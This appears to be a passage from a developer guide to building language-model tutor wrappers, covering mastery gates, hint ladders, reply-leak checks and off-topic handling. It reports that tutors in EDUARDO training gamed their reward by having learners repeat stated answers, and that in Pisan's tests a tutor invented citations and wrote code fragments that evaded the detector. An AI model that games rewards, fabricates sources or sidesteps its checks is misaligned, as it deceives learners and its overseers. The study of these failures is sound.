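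Yes-or-no questions are much easier to guess. With a guess rate of 0.5, the chance of guessing two in a row correctly is 25%. Dana would need three right answers, which bring the estimate to 0.946 before the learning step and 0.951 after it, so the gate opens only if the code checks the estimate after that step.

Developers normally fit the four numbers to records of past students. Badrinath and colleagues give typical values for algebra: a prior of 0.08, a slip rate of 0.05, a guess rate of 0.15 and a learning rate of 0.3. With these values, a learner who makes no mistakes needs three right answers to move on. A teacher with a new lesson has no records, so would have to invent the numbers. In that case, a rule such as "two right in a row without help" works nearly as well and is easier to explain to a learner who asks why she has to do another question.

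The standard version also assumes that learners never forget, so a high estimate saved on Tuesday may be too generous a month later.

### Why 0.95 is not a universal pass mark

Developers often use 0.95 as the cutoff, as Kadir did in ES-LLMs. Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, trace it to work on BKT in the 1990s, where it meant a 95% chance that the student knew the skill. Newer neural models usually predict something else, the chance that the next answer will be right. The two are related by:

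P(next answer right) = P(L)(1 − S) + (1 − P(L))G

With Dana's slip and guess rates, a 0.95 chance that she knows the skill means a 0.865 chance that her next answer is right. Even if she certainly knew the skill, the chance of a right answer would be only 0.90. A gate that requires a well-calibrated prediction of at least 0.95 that her next answer will be right would therefore never open.

Meng and colleagues applied 12 cutoffs to the output of six models on records from four sets of students. In ASSISTments, a collection of American middle-school mathematics practice records, they examined each student's sequence of answers on each skill. At a cutoff of 0.80, 88.9% of these sequences passed with BKT and 11.3% passed with Deep Knowledge Tracing, a neural network.

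Raising the BKT cutoff from 0.50 to 0.80 changed students' performance on their next few questions by at most half a percentage point in any of the four collections. BKT barely predicted which answers would be right. Given one right answer and one wrong answer, it gave the right one a higher chance of being correct only 51% to 57% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. A better version of BKT might have done more, since Badrinath and colleagues cite a study in which allowing for forgetting brought it level with Deep Knowledge Tracing on several datasets.

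Strict cutoffs also held back weaker students more. Those with the strongest earlier results got through up to 3.26 times as often as those with the weakest, and the gap in later performance did not reliably shrink. To choose a cutoff τ, Meng and colleagues weigh three things:

U(τ) = H − aN − c(1 − C)

H is the share of correct answers after the gate, N is the amount of practice needed to reach it (scaled from 0 to 1), and C is the share of runs that reach it. A teacher who wants to spare students extra practice raises the weight a, and one who wants more of them to advance raises the weight c. Meng and colleagues tried 30 combinations of these weights, and in half of them the best cutoffs for BKT and the neural models differed by more than 0.10.

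The researchers applied these cutoffs to old records, so no cutoff held back a real student. They cite a randomised study that did test a gate in use, on the learning platform ALEKS. A stricter mastery rule there improved retention modestly, though the gain varied between students and subjects.

Counting right answers works less well if the tutor cannot go back to earlier topics. In Tio and colleagues' simulation, requiring three good answers in a row led to full mastery in fewer than half of the sessions, though learners got through 85% of the topics on average. The tutor followed a fixed order, so a learner who moved on too early got stuck on every later topic that depended on the missed one. Giving every topic the same number of turns was even less effective, as no session reached full mastery and learners mastered 56% of the topics.

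### CoMeT: two records instead of one

A learner may be working well on a point without having settled it. A wrapper that keeps only one record has to treat her as either finished or stuck. CoMeT keeps a checklist of decisions and a separate record of how much help the tutor is giving.

The decisions are the ones that a program turns on. In the bus-fare task, for example, the learner has to decide whether 9:00 counts as peak time. Let U be the set of open decisions and c the decisions that the learner's latest message or work settles. The checklist update just removes them:

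Uₜ₊₁ = Uₜ \ cₜ

The level of help, r, follows a different rule:

- If the learner made use of the last help, r returns to 1.
- If the tutor gave help and the learner did not use it, r goes up by 1.
- Otherwise r stays the same.

At level 1 the tutor names the decision and points to where the answer is, such as the words "before 9am". At level 2 it narrows the question with a specific hint. At level 3 it works through a similar case, such as a shop that delivers free on orders above $50 but charges for an order of exactly $50. It then asks the learner to apply the idea to the bus fare. If the learner still doesn't use the help, the tutor concedes by making that one decision, explaining it and moving to the next. It never asks about a conceded decision again.

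Asking for help and asking the tutor to write the program both add to the same count, so a learner can't restart the questions by rewording the request. A learner's question that the tutor can answer directly, such as where the editor is, doesn't add to the count.

The code checks whether a learner has settled a decision by looking for set patterns in her messages. It applies a looser test to whether she has used the help. If no pattern matches, a model gives a one-word judgement, and if that is unclear, a long enough message counts as using the help. The researchers chose to err on the learner's side so that the help would not keep increasing while she was working. This is safe because the looser test only lowers the level of help and can't tick anything off the checklist.

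The paper describes the levels inconsistently. In the main text, the tutor asks three times before the concession, as described above, but some of the instructions in an appendix have it ask twice and forbid a third ask. The results show learners responding to three asks, so the main text probably describes the version they used.

### What happened with 131 learners

Hou and colleagues compared CoMeT with two other tutors. One was an unrestricted assistant that answered questions and wrote code on request. The other only asked questions, unless the learner gave up or went a set number of rounds without success. All three used Claude Haiku 4.5. Each of the 131 adults did three Python tasks, one with each tutor, making 393 sessions.

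| Measure | Unrestricted assistant | Question-only tutor | CoMeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the tutor surrendered the full answer | 59.5% | 16.0% | 6.1% |
| Sessions in which the learner asked it to write the work | 51.1% | 23.7% | 50.4% |
| Sessions in which tutor-written work went into the learner's workspace | 23.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% |
| Lines of code written by the tutor, per session | 15.4 | 4.5 | 25.3 |
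| Complete programs written in the chat, per session | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.89 |
| Learner messages per session | 5.0 | 14.0 | 16.8 |
| Frustration, from 1 to 5 | 2.02 | 2.73 | 2.44 |

CoMeT's 6.1% is the share of sessions in which its ordinary help wasn't enough and the learner triggered the emergency release by giving up or staying stuck. The first row can't be used to compare all three tutors, because it counts these releases for two of them but counts sessions with a complete program for the unrestricted assistant. CoMeT probably produced complete programs in more than 6.1% of its sessions, since it wrote about as many in the chat as the unrestricted assistant did. If they had all appeared in 6.1% of its sessions, each of those sessions would have contained an average of nearly 15.

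The comparison between CoMeT and the question-only tutor is fairer, because the same release applied to both. The release opened in 8 of CoMeT's 131 sessions and in 21 of the question-only tutor's. Learners rated CoMeT less frustrating than the question-only tutor but more frustrating than the unrestricted assistant. However, when they had to name the most frustrating of the three, 40 chose CoMeT and 40 chose the question-only tutor.

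CoMeT put more of its own work into the workspace than the assistant that wrote anything on request. It added this work after the learner had settled the open decisions or failed to use three rounds of help. Learners reported thinking harder with CoMeT than with the assistant (3.44 against 2.98 out of 5) and attributed less of the finished work to the tutor. This approach may suit a course that teaches people to specify programs. But Dana's lesson is meant to teach her the conversion, so a tutor that did it for her after she had chosen the denominator would defeat the purpose.

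### When it was safe to reduce help

Learners often didn't answer CoMeT's questions. They made use of the first question 37.0% of the time, the second 27.5% and the third 21.8%. CoMeT reduced its help 551 times. Of the 515 cases the researchers coded, only 282 followed an answer to the tutor's question. In most of the others, the learner had pasted in a plan or program without replying.

For each case, the researchers checked which decisions were still open and whether the tutor later had to concede any of them. Having to concede one suggests that the tutor had reduced help too soon.

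| What the learner had just done | Open decisions | Later conceded |
|---|---|---|
| Explained a decision, correctly or not | 669 | 30.3% |
| Pasted a plan or program | 332 | 25.9% |
| Said that all was well | 49 | 20.4% |
| Asked the tutor to decide, or objected | 86 | 33.7% |
| Wrote about a different decision | 20 | 65.0% |
| Wrote about the interface | 51 | 54.9% |

Full explanations did no better than pasted programs or brief assurances. What seemed to matter was whether the reply addressed the decision the tutor had asked about. Hou and colleagues attribute this to the tutor's question, which had already named the decision and pointed to the answer. Even a short reply on the same subject therefore suggested that the learner had understood what to work on, while a long, careful reply about something else suggested that she had not. A rule based on length or detail would be most likely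 to let her move on after the long, off-topic reply. The coders sorted replies by content, not word count, so the study did not test the effect of length directly.

The 65% figure represents 13 of 20 decisions. Cases in the study had about 2.4 open decisions each, so those 20 may come from only eight or nine messages. They also account for most of the difference in the broader comparison. Across all replies that missed the decision, the tutor later conceded 40.3% of 72 open decisions, against 28.8% of 1,084 for replies that addressed it. Without the 20, the first figure falls to about 16 of 52, or 31%. The explanation is plausible and easy to apply in a wrapper, but a larger study could easily overturn it.

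Using this result to open a gate would also be a mistake. Learners who said all was well had the lowest rate of later concessions, perhaps because they stopped asking for help and so the tutor had nothing to concede. Their programs may have been right or wrong. When Dana types "yeah got it" about the conversion, the tutor can reasonably stop hinting and let her try, but she still has to type 3/12 before the lesson moves to the addition.

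### What the study cannot settle

CoMeT also had gates between the phases of each task, but the first two were easy to pass because they didn't check how well learners had done the work. Learners had to submit a plan, however poor, to leave the planning phase, and run their code once without a crash to leave the coding phase. The last phase asked them to judge their own work before the tests ran.

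The paper is unclear about whether the unrestricted assistant had these gates. The main text lists them among the features all three tutors shared, but according to an appendix, this assistant "has no gate to violate". Its instructions suggest that it did have them, because they describe the code editor as locked during planning and submitting a plan as all the phase requires. If the assistant had the gates, the study has no condition without them and can't show what they added. Otherwise, the gates may explain part of the difference between the assistant and CoMeT.

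The analysis excludes 30 of the 162 people who started because they left at least one of the three tasks unfinished. They may include the learners a demanding tutor served worst. Everyone worked in a single sitting, and no one took a later test or did a task without a tutor. The results therefore cover effort, frustration and who wrote the code, but not what anyone learned.

### Letting a stuck learner out

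CoMeT's concession gives up a single decision and keeps asking about the rest, so a phase can't have more concessions than decisions. The emergency release is another kind of exit, which opens when a learner says she is giving up or after a set number of rounds, one fewer if she shows signs of distress. A learner who works this out can type "I give up" to get the answer, and no one can tell from the log whether she meant it. Hou and colleagues suggest that CoMeT's learners had less reason to try this, because answering the question was easier.

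*KnowSim* (2026), which tests AI assistants on simulated users who learn as they talk, ends a conversation for one of two reasons. The first is that the user knows at least 80% of the required points well. The second is persistent lack of progress, which the program checks from the fifth turn. It looks at the last five turns and stops if at least two of these are true:

- The user was overloaded in four or more of the turns.
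- The user's knowledge of every point failed to improve.
- The assistant mentioned none of the points.

If neither reason applies, the conversation ends after 15 turns. A wrapper can't measure a real learner's overload or knowledge, but it can count failed tries and detect whether the checklist has changed. The third sign is worth keeping because it shows when the tutor has gone off task, rather than the learner being stuck.

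CoMeT takes a decision off its list whether the learner settled it or the tutor supplied it, which is fine when the goal is a finished program. When the goal is learning, a tutor's checklist needs to mark each step as open, demonstrated by the learner, or supplied by the tutor.

### Writing a gate

The gate at the end of Dana's lesson can serve as an example.

1. Write the condition as something the learner does. "Understands how to add fractions" is too vague for code to check. "Solves a new sum without being told any step" can be checked from the record.

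2. Use a test wherever code can decide. Here it compares the value of Dana's answer with 7/10, so 14/20 passes as well. If the lesson also asks why the denominators must match, a separate model can judge her explanation with a correct one in front of it.

3. Decide which error does more harm, and set the amount of evidence accordingly. Between two steps of a sum, one right answer is enough, because the next step will soon expose a lucky guess. At the end of the lesson nothing will, so the teacher might ask for two new sums, which costs a learner who already knows the method an extra minute or so.

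4. Check who did the work. If the tutor gave away 5/10 while helping with 1/2 + 1/5, a correct 7/10 no longer meets the condition, and the tutor should set another sum.

5. Try the gate on messages that should open it and messages that should not, and count the errors of each kind. "7/10", "its 14/20" and "seven tenths" should open it. "yeah got it", "my friend got 7/10" and "7/10 or 2/7?" should not. Learners' real messages should join the list as they come in.

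6. Choose what happens when the evidence is unclear. For "7/10 or 2/7?", the tutor can ask Dana which one she would choose and why. The gate stays shut, but the tutor doesn't tell her that she is wrong.

7. Leave a way back. If Dana passes the conversion gate and then tries to add 4/12 and 4/12, the code should reopen the conversion of 1/4.

8. Give the gate an exit. After three failed tries, the tutor works through 1/2 + 1/5 with Dana, records the steps it supplied and sets 1/4 + 1/5. If she can't solve that one either, the lesson ends with the second sum marked as unfinished. The tutor tells her which steps she did herself and sends her teacher a note about the one she is stuck on.

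## Limiting what a reply may reveal

The gate on Dana's conversion stays shut until she types 3/12, but it can't stop the model from telling her the answer first. Suppose the lesson is in the right state, the wrapper has chosen a hint, and the model writes, "A quarter of twelve is three, so how many twelfths do you have?" The reply looks like a hint, and a search for 3/12 or 7/12 finds nothing in it. Dana types 3/12, the gate opens, and the system records the step as hers even though the tutor did it.

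A wrapper therefore also has to limit the content of each reply. Pisan gives the fullest account of how to do this, including what went wrong while tuning the limits. Pisan's tutor teaches data structures, the ways a program can organise information, in the voice of the course's instructor.

### A ladder with eight rungs

Pisan's hint ladder runs from H0 to H7. The last column adapts it to Dana's conversion of 1/4.

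| Rung | Help in the programming course | In Dana's lesson |
|---|---|---|
| H0 | Acknowledge and encourage | "You've got one of the two." |
| H1 | Restate or clarify the problem | "You're turning 1/4 into twelfths." |
| H2 | Point to a concept, slide or definition | "Look back at equivalent fractions." |
| H3 | Ask a leading question about the very next step | "What do you multiply 4 by to get 12?" |
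| H4 | Describe the approach in words | "Multiply the top and bottom by the same number." |
| H5 | Work through an example on a different problem | "To turn 1/5 into tenths, double both numbers: 2/10." |
| H6 | Give an outline of the code with the key lines blank | "1/4 = (1 × __)/(4 × __)" |
| H7 | Show the full solution | "1/4 = 3/12" |

The tutor may not write any code up to H4. H7 is available only when the instructor switches it on, so a student can't reach it by staying stuck. By contrast, the ladder in Hou and colleagues' CoMeT ends with the tutor conceding one decision.

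A later rung doesn't always reveal more than an earlier one. In Dana's lesson, the H3 question almost reveals what she should do, while the H4 description leaves her to find the number. A teacher who uses someone else's ladder should write out each rung for a real exercise and reorder them if necessary.

### Setting the ceiling

Before the main model writes anything, ordinary code sets the help ceiling from stored data:

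1. It looks up how well the student has mastered the current goal. Weaker students get a higher ceiling and stronger students a lower one, so that they do more of the work. If a turn involves several goals, the weakest one counts.
2. If the student has shown some code and asked for help with it, the ceiling rises to at least H4.
3. If the instructor has switched on full explanations, it rises to H7.
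4. If the goal is part of an exam in progress, the ceiling drops almost to nothing, whatever the instructor's setting.
5. Any restriction for bad conduct applies last, so nothing can lift it.

Demanding the answer doesn't lower the ceiling. Pisan worries that students who meet too many refusals will go back to an unguarded chatbot.

The code never receives the student's words, but the second rule depends on them indirectly because a classifier must report whether the message contains code. A student could therefore raise a low ceiling by pasting in any program. The student would get a description in words at most, so a mislabelled message does little damage here.

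If lucky guesses have inflated a student's mastery estimate, the tutor could move on too early and then also offer less help with the next topic.

### Checking the draft

The main model's standing prompt is about 160,000 characters long and includes the ladder and material from the instructor's lectures. The code adds a short instruction at the end that states the current ceiling. Two checks then test whether the draft stays within that ceiling.

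The detector is fixed code that looks for C++, the language of the course. In its lenient mode, it allows short illustrations and templates with blanks. When the ceiling forbids code, a strict mode removes even the opening line of a function. The reply normally appears on the student's screen as the model writes it, so the detector holds back each block of code until it is complete, then either releases it or replaces it with a sentence in the tutor's voice. Students can't change the result by arguing, but the detector misses solutions explained in prose.

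The judge, a second and smaller model, checks prose. It runs only on risky turns, such as those during an exam, those involving code when the ceiling forbids it, and those the classifier has labelled as an attempt to get round the rules. It receives the limits for the turn, the draft and any retrieved course material. It doesn't receive the student's message, so the student can't try to persuade it. It returns "allow", "revise" or "block", with the rule concerned and a one-sentence reason.

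If the judge returns "revise", the reply is rewritten once, with the stock pointer to the course material as a fallback. According to Pisan's description, only the detector checks the rewrite, so one that gives the solution in prose could reach the student. The judge could check the rewrite too, but that would require another call.

### One debugging turn

Tomas, an invented student, has written a C++ program that adds up a list of scores. C++ numbers list positions from 0, so three scores occupy positions 0, 1 and 2. His loop runs while `i <= scores.size()`, so it also tries position 3. He pastes the loop and types "keeps crashing, whats wrong".

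1. The classifier labels this as a genuine question about loops and notes that it contains code.
2. Tomas has a strong record on loops, which alone might give him a ceiling of H2. The code in his message raises it to H4, so the tutor may describe an approach but may not write any code.
3. Another small model suggests opening with a request for a prediction.
4. The main model drafts, "You wrote less-than-or-equal where you need less-than."
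5. The detector finds no code. The judge returns "revise" because the draft names the bug.
6. The main model tries again: "Say the list holds three scores. Which positions does your loop visit, and do they all exist?"
7. The detector finds no code in this draft either, and Tomas receives it.

If the second draft had contained the corrected line as a block of code, Tomas would have received the stock pointer instead.

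### What the test runs found

At first, the judge had no clear rule against naming the bug. Pisan added one after a series of test runs with four scripted students, one genuinely stuck and three trying in different ways to extract answers. Each run sent about two dozen turns through the live system, with no real learners, and cost less than a dollar. A stronger model, the auditor, then graded the replies.

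Pisan wanted the judge to revise at most 5% of replies to honest requests for help, and wanted at least 95% of replies to stay under the ceiling when students pushed for more. The table leaves out some intermediate runs.

| Run | Replies to honest requests revised | Replies within the ceiling | Changes before the next run shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 54% reported, about 77% in fact | Gave the auditor the course sources; added the strict detector and the H4 minimum for students who show code |
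| 2 | 43% | 96% | Recorded the judge's reasons; allowed only retrieved sources as citations; applied the H4 minimum to any turn involving code |
| 3 | 0% | 96% | Banned naming the bug; stopped demanding a source for general programming facts |
| Final | 0% | 100% | |

About half of the violations in the first run were measurement errors. The auditor hadn't received the slides and textbook passages that the judge had seen, so it treated genuine citations as unsupported. Pisan corrected this by regrading the same replies with the sources attached. The remaining violations were real, because the model had responded to pressure by writing code fragments too short or too full of blanks for the lenient detector to catch.

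The high revision rate had a different cause. The ceiling for a strong student with buggy code was so low that almost any useful hint exceeded it, and the judge was correctly enforcing a bad limit. Pisan introduced the H4 minimum to fix this, but the rate didn't change. The log recorded which replies the judge had rejected but not why, so Pisan added the reasons and ran the test again.

Two thirds of the remaining rejections involved invented citations. The instructions required the model to base every claim about the course on retrieved material, and when the search found nothing relevant, the model made up a plausible source. In the other third, the model wrote code where the ceiling forbade it. The classifier had labelled "here is my code, what is wrong?" as a question instead of an attempt, so the H4 minimum never applied.

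In further runs, the model avoided code but told students exactly which symbol was wrong. Pisan's ladder separates prose from code, so these replies counted as prose even though they left students nothing to work out. The new rule allows the tutor to point to the area of the error and ask one leading question. The last rejection of an honest request was the judge's mistake, because it had required a course source for a general fact about C++.

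So some of the caution behind the 43% was needed. When the judge rejected an invented citation, it protected an honest student from a false reference. Simply making the judge more lenient would have improved the figure but made the tutor worse.

The final scores are encouraging, but one bad reply is the difference between 96% and 100%. Pisan also revised the rules in response to the same scripts, and another model graded the result.

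### What strict checking costs

A check can perform well on the examples used to tune it and still miss leaks in new ones. In *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, Kadir, who also built ES-LLMs, tested fixed rules on 200 constructed replies. The rules caught 40% of the leaks and wrongly rejected 80% of the harmless replies. After revision, they classified all 200 correctly, but they caught no leaks in a second set of 200 examples with disguised answers. On that second set, a judge model caught 83% of the leaks and wrongly rejected 4% of the harmless replies.

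Kadir also measured how checking affects the quality of the help. He ran the same 599 drafts by Gemini 3.5 through several versions of the wrapper, which replaced each rejected draft with a stock reply. Three other models then looked for leaks and rated helpfulness from 1 to 2. The last two rows show tutors that wrote their own replies to the same 599 prompts.

| Tutor | Replies replaced | Leaks found by most judges | Helpfulness |
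|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5, no check | 0 | 181 | 1.92 |
| With fixed rules | 503 | 11 | 1.39 |
| With fixed rules and a judge model | 505 | 14 | 1.38 |
| With the strictest rules | 581 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Stock hints only, no language model | – | 0 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 with a tutoring prompt, no check | 0 | 19 | 1.90 |

The strictest version replaced 97% of the language model's drafts, so the model contributed almost nothing, and a tutor that used only stock hints scored slightly better. Adding the judge model to the fixed rules brought no reliable gain, partly because the rules had already rejected most of what it might have caught.

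The last row changes both the model and the prompt, so it doesn't separate the effect of one from the other. Even so, an unchecked tutor with 19 leaks and nearly full marks for helpfulness is a better starting point than one with 181 leaks and a check that replaces five out of six replies. A developer should try to improve the tutor's drafts before making the check stricter.

The checks also helped when scripted students tried 12 ways of extracting answers to 40 new problems. Leaks fell from 42 to 8 in 480 conversations, and helpfulness fell by about 0.19. Six of those eight leaks came from one problem.

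But the panel of models that produced these counts missed most of the leaks that people saw. Three people rated 240 of the replies. Among the replies on which they reached a clear verdict, most of them saw a leak in 32 of 117 unchecked replies and 16 of 119 checked ones. The panel had flagged only about a tenth of those 48 leaks. By the human count, checking roughly halved the leaks instead of cutting them by four fifths. There were only three raters and they often disagreed, but their ratings show that a tutor can still leak when a model judge finds no leaks.

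### Keeping answers out of reach

Giving the model less information to reveal can reduce the reliance on checks. *Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback* (2026), a test of how well models improve code when they receive hints, limits the information given to the model that writes the hints. For a low-level hint, that model receives the failing inputs and how the output differs from the correct output, but not the probable location of the fault. The system still checks each hint and requests another if it reveals too much.

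This works when the secret is hard to find, but it does little for Dana because any current model can work out 3/12 on its own.

A check on one reply also can't detect help that adds up. One turn may reveal a method and the next a number, until almost nothing is left for the learner to do. *Leaks by Installments* proposes a record, kept across sessions, of what the tutor has revealed. Before sending a reply, the code works out C, the set of steps that the learner could then complete from everything the tutor has disclosed. It withholds the reply if C includes the final answer, or if

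|C \ S| / |V \ S| > 0.5

where V is all the steps and S is the steps that the learner has already demonstrated. In words, the tutor may not put more than half of the remaining work within reach. Steps that the learner has done herself don't count against her.

In a test with two small models as tutors, 60 four-step problems and scripted learners, the record cut leaks through similar worked examples from 58% to 8% for one tutor and from 100% to 18% for the other. Scripted honest learners still finished 98% of the problems. When requests were spread over several sessions, the record reduced leaks no more than a check within each session did.

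Whether a worked example counts as a leak depends on the lesson. Pisan allows one at H5. If the tutor shows Dana every step of 1/2 + 1/5, she can solve 1/4 + 1/5 by copying the method. This rule would forbid that, though many teachers would call it learning. The rule suits graded homework better than a first lesson on fractions.

### When there is no answer to hide

In creative group work, there may be no correct answer to search for. *A pedagogically guided LLM framework for scaffolding human–AI cocreation* (Ul Haq, 2026) considers students who develop ideas together for a project. A tutor can still do their work for them, either by supplying an idea they were meant to think of or by deciding which of their ideas deserves attention. Ul Haq calls the first functional substitution and the second attentional substitution.

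Suppose a group of students is listing ways to save energy at school. A tutor that asks "Why not add a school-wide competition?" would be giving them an idea. Asking "Could you develop the second idea?" would add no ideas but would still choose the group's focus. An acceptable reply would ask what kinds of ideas they have so far and what else they might explore.

Telling Dana to "look again at your second fraction" reveals no part of the answer, but it does tell her where her mistake is. If the teacher wants her to learn to check her own work, that reply reveals too much.

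In Ul Haq's design, a teacher writes down what the group must produce and which decisions are the group's to make. Code then applies a chain of checks that differs from Pisan's in several ways.

| | Pisan | Ul Haq |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model writes | Set a help ceiling from the student's record | Confirm that help is allowed now, and that the teacher has approved the activity and its guidance |
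| Fixed check on the draft | Look for code | Confirm that the reply has an allowed form |
| Judge model's information | Limits, draft and sources | Also the group's own entries |
| After a failed check | One rewrite with the fault named | Perhaps a limited retry, with only the general type of fault |
| If no reply passes | Stock pointer | Stock reply to a request; silence if the tutor was offering help unasked |
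| Just before delivery | Nothing further | Confirm that the group hasn't moved on |

Ul Haq's judge needs the group's earlier entries to check whether "a competition" is a new idea. This exposes the judge to instructions hidden in students' text, a risk that Pisan avoids by withholding the message. The last check is worth copying in any lesson where the learner can keep working while the model generates a reply.

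Ul Haq hasn't built the system, so the framework has no evaluation results, and the sample replies are constructed examples, not model output. Ul Haq proposes that, before any classroom use, people label test replies in each language, age group and activity to measure how often the judge accepts bad replies and rejects good ones. Recognising a subtle shift of focus is probably harder than spotting a line of C++, so whether the design is usable could depend on the judge's error rate.

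### Training a tutor to withhold

Developers can also train the tutor model so that it drafts fewer leaks to begin with. Macina and colleagues did this in October 2026 with reinforcement learning. Their tutors, called EDUARDO, taught a small language model one mathematics problem at a time. The reward started from the learner's improvement on a similar problem:

gain = (success after − success before) / (1 − success before)

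If the learner solved 25% of attempts before the conversation and 55% after it, the gain was 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40. Long replies and long private reasoning reduced the reward. A judge model also read each conversation, and the reward was −0.2 regardless of the gain if the tutor had said something false or given away the solution.

Under the judge's strict definition, a reply handed over the solution if it stated the answer before the learner did, named the key method before the learner had tried anything, or laid out the whole path so that only arithmetic was left. Phrasing a step as a question didn't excuse it, so "What do you get when you factor out x?" counted as telling the learner to factor out x.

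The table shows how often tutors gave away the solution on 494 new problems. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model.

| Starting model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 17% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23% | 25% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98% | 32% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9% | 9% |

The two smallest models look worse after training partly because they had often sent empty messages before it, which can't reveal the solution. Only the 14B model clearly improved. Without this training, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the solution away in 5% of conversations and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 7%.

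Training did change how the largest model taught in a separate test based on transcripts of human tutoring. The model supplied an answer in 2.2% of its moves, down from 15.5%, and asked the learner to justify something in 21.8%, up from 9.0%. This test used a plainer prompt, so the untrained model may have had less instruction to withhold answers and more room to improve.

The tutors also learned to exploit the reward during development, for example by stating the answer and having the learner repeat it, so that it appeared in the learner's replies.

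*SHERPA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) built a reply check into the tutor's training. The tutor, based on Qwen3-8B, taught a weaker model that played several types of student, such as those who wanted a problem broken into parts and those who wanted to compare two approaches. A judge model blocked any tutor message that contained the final answer or didn't suit the student's preference. The student never saw a blocked message, and the tutor received no reward for it. The reward was based on the student's improvement on the problem they had just discussed.

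Students answered 36% of problems correctly without help, 48.6% after lessons from the untrained tutor and 69.0% after lessons from the trained one. In 960 comparisons of single replies, 96 high-school teachers preferred the trained tutor 79.6% of the time, excluding ties. Neither result shows that the trained tutor reveals answers less often. With students who had no preference, 83.0% of the tutor's messages passed the check for revealed answers and required format before training, and 82.5% passed after.

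SHERPA's check was also much looser than the one used for EDUARDO. It counted a reply as a leak only if it gave the final answer or a calculation that works out to it. It would block "4/12 + 3/12", but a tutor could still tell Dana that 1/3 is 4/12 and 1/4 is 3/12, leaving her only the addition. Since the student could look back at the conversation during the test, such partial solutions may have raised the scores.

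The results of EDUARDO and SHERPA seem to conflict on penalties, but the penalties weren't equivalent. EDUARDO's 4B tutor gave away the solution about twice as often without them, while SHERPA's tutor taught worse when Xu and colleagues added large ones. In SHERPA, however, leaked answers never reached the student anyway, and the penalty also punished the tutor for misjudging what kind of explanation the student wanted.

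### Why a trained tutor still needs checks

These results support using training to supplement reply checks rather than replace them. If the best EDUARDO tutor taught one problem to each of 30 learners, it would still give the solution away to about three of them. Both training methods relied on a judge model to detect leaks, so a tutor may learn to avoid only the leaks that its judge can detect.

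A help ceiling also changes from turn to turn, whereas training builds in one style of teaching that prompts barely change. The 27B tutor might keep withholding a full explanation after a teacher had allowed one, or say too much during an exam. Kadir found that even an ordinary model doesn't always give the answer when it is allowed to. In 20 cases where the teacher's settings allowed a worked answer, the model gave one in 14, and the wrapper supplied the other six.

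Training can also remove a behaviour the lesson needs. The 27B tutor stopped setting independent work because each training conversation ended after one problem, so setting further practice could never earn a reward. On its own, it would probably never give Dana her second sum.

Training can reduce the number of drafts that a check has to reject, so learners get fewer stock replies and wait less. A large platform might find that worth the expense. A teacher with one course can get the same benefit more easily from a stronger general model with a good tutoring prompt. The wrapper can then search every draft for the stored answers and call a judge model only when a learner is pressing for the solution or the tutor is discussing the learner's mistake.

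## Handling off-topic turns and requests to change the subject

A hint ladder is designed for a learner who is still working on the problem. Suppose Dana is halfway through converting 1/4 when she types "do you have a favourite colour". None of the hints fits her message. If the wrapper counts it as a failed try, it could give her the answer after two more messages like it.

Learners sometimes stray off topic, but they usually come back. Of the school conversations examined in *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (2026), 13.1% included an off-topic exchange, but fewer than 1% went off track overall. Tutors don't always help students return to the task, and *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026) describes language-model teachers that passively follow the student from one topic to the next.

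Many developers handle off-topic messages with a single rule in the prompt. The high-school tutor in *Learning to Prompt* (2026) is instructed to politely decline anything outside its subject and steer the student back. *OffTopicEval* (2025) gives an example prompt for a language tutor that answers every request outside its scope with the same apology. That apology suits a request for help with hacking, but it would be a poor reply to a student who asks when the homework is due and a harmful one to a child who says she is scared to go home.

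### Five kinds of message

A wrapper can give each kind of message its own rule. In this table, Dana is still converting 1/4.

| Kind | Example | Reply | State that follows | How the lesson resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant answer | "my cat is called waffles" | A few friendly words | Convert, with no failed try added | The tutor asks the same question in simpler words |
| Useful digression | "why is it called a denominator" | A short answer | Convert, paused | The tutor links its answer to the waiting question |
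| Wish to change topic | "can we do percentages" | A check that she means it | Convert, saved; then the new topic, if the teacher allows it | The tutor offers the saved place next time |
| Disclosure of distress | "i dont want to go home after this" | Concern, and a route to a person who can help | Lesson suspended, school alerted | Only when Dana wants to go on and staff have no objection |
| Harmful content | An insult or a threat | A fixed refusal with a reason | Convert, unchanged; ended if the message is serious | The tutor repeats the question |

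One message can fit several categories, so the wrapper should check for distress first and irrelevance last. It should also check for an answer. If Dana types "3/12. can we stop now", the code needs to record the conversion before it handles the request to stop.

*Regulating the AI Tutor* (2026) describes a mathematics tutor for adolescents that required at least six valid turns on the task. A detector with four rules excluded empty and irrelevant messages from that count and from the conversation history. This stops a learner from reaching the end by typing nonsense. Any safety check has to run before such a filter, because the filter could otherwise discard a message that an adult needed to see.

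### Leaving the script and coming back

The developer can treat a digression as a pause. The code saves the current state, the unanswered question, the number of failed tries and the help ceiling, then restores all four once the tutor has dealt with the message. This is simpler than giving each of the five states in Dana's lesson its own way out and back for each kind of message, which would require 50 transitions.

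*FlowAgent* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea for service assistants, such as one that books hospital appointments. A node for answering questions outside the procedure is always available because it has no prerequisites. The other nodes still have prerequisites, so the assistant can't announce a booking that it hasn't made.

Shi and colleagues tested their system with simulated users who changed their minds, jumped ahead or avoided the assistant's questions. With GPT-4o as the assistant, the system's success rate on the company's own tasks was 68% in ordinary conversations and 32% in these harder ones. A version that had only a written description of the procedure fell from 63% to 18%. With GPT-4o, the system's success rate more than halved on all three sets of tasks, though Shi and colleagues call its decline "slight". They didn't test a fixed graph, so the comparison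 can't show whether their design handles digressions better than one.

### Recognising a wish to change topic

Rori is a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp, used mainly in West Africa. In the summer of 2024, every new student began with a GPT-3.5 conversation about the history of mathematics in Africa. Many got frustrated because they couldn't leave it. *Detecting Student Intent for Chat-Based Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Cutler, Levonian and Christie, 2025) tested classifiers that could spot these students and let the system offer them something else.

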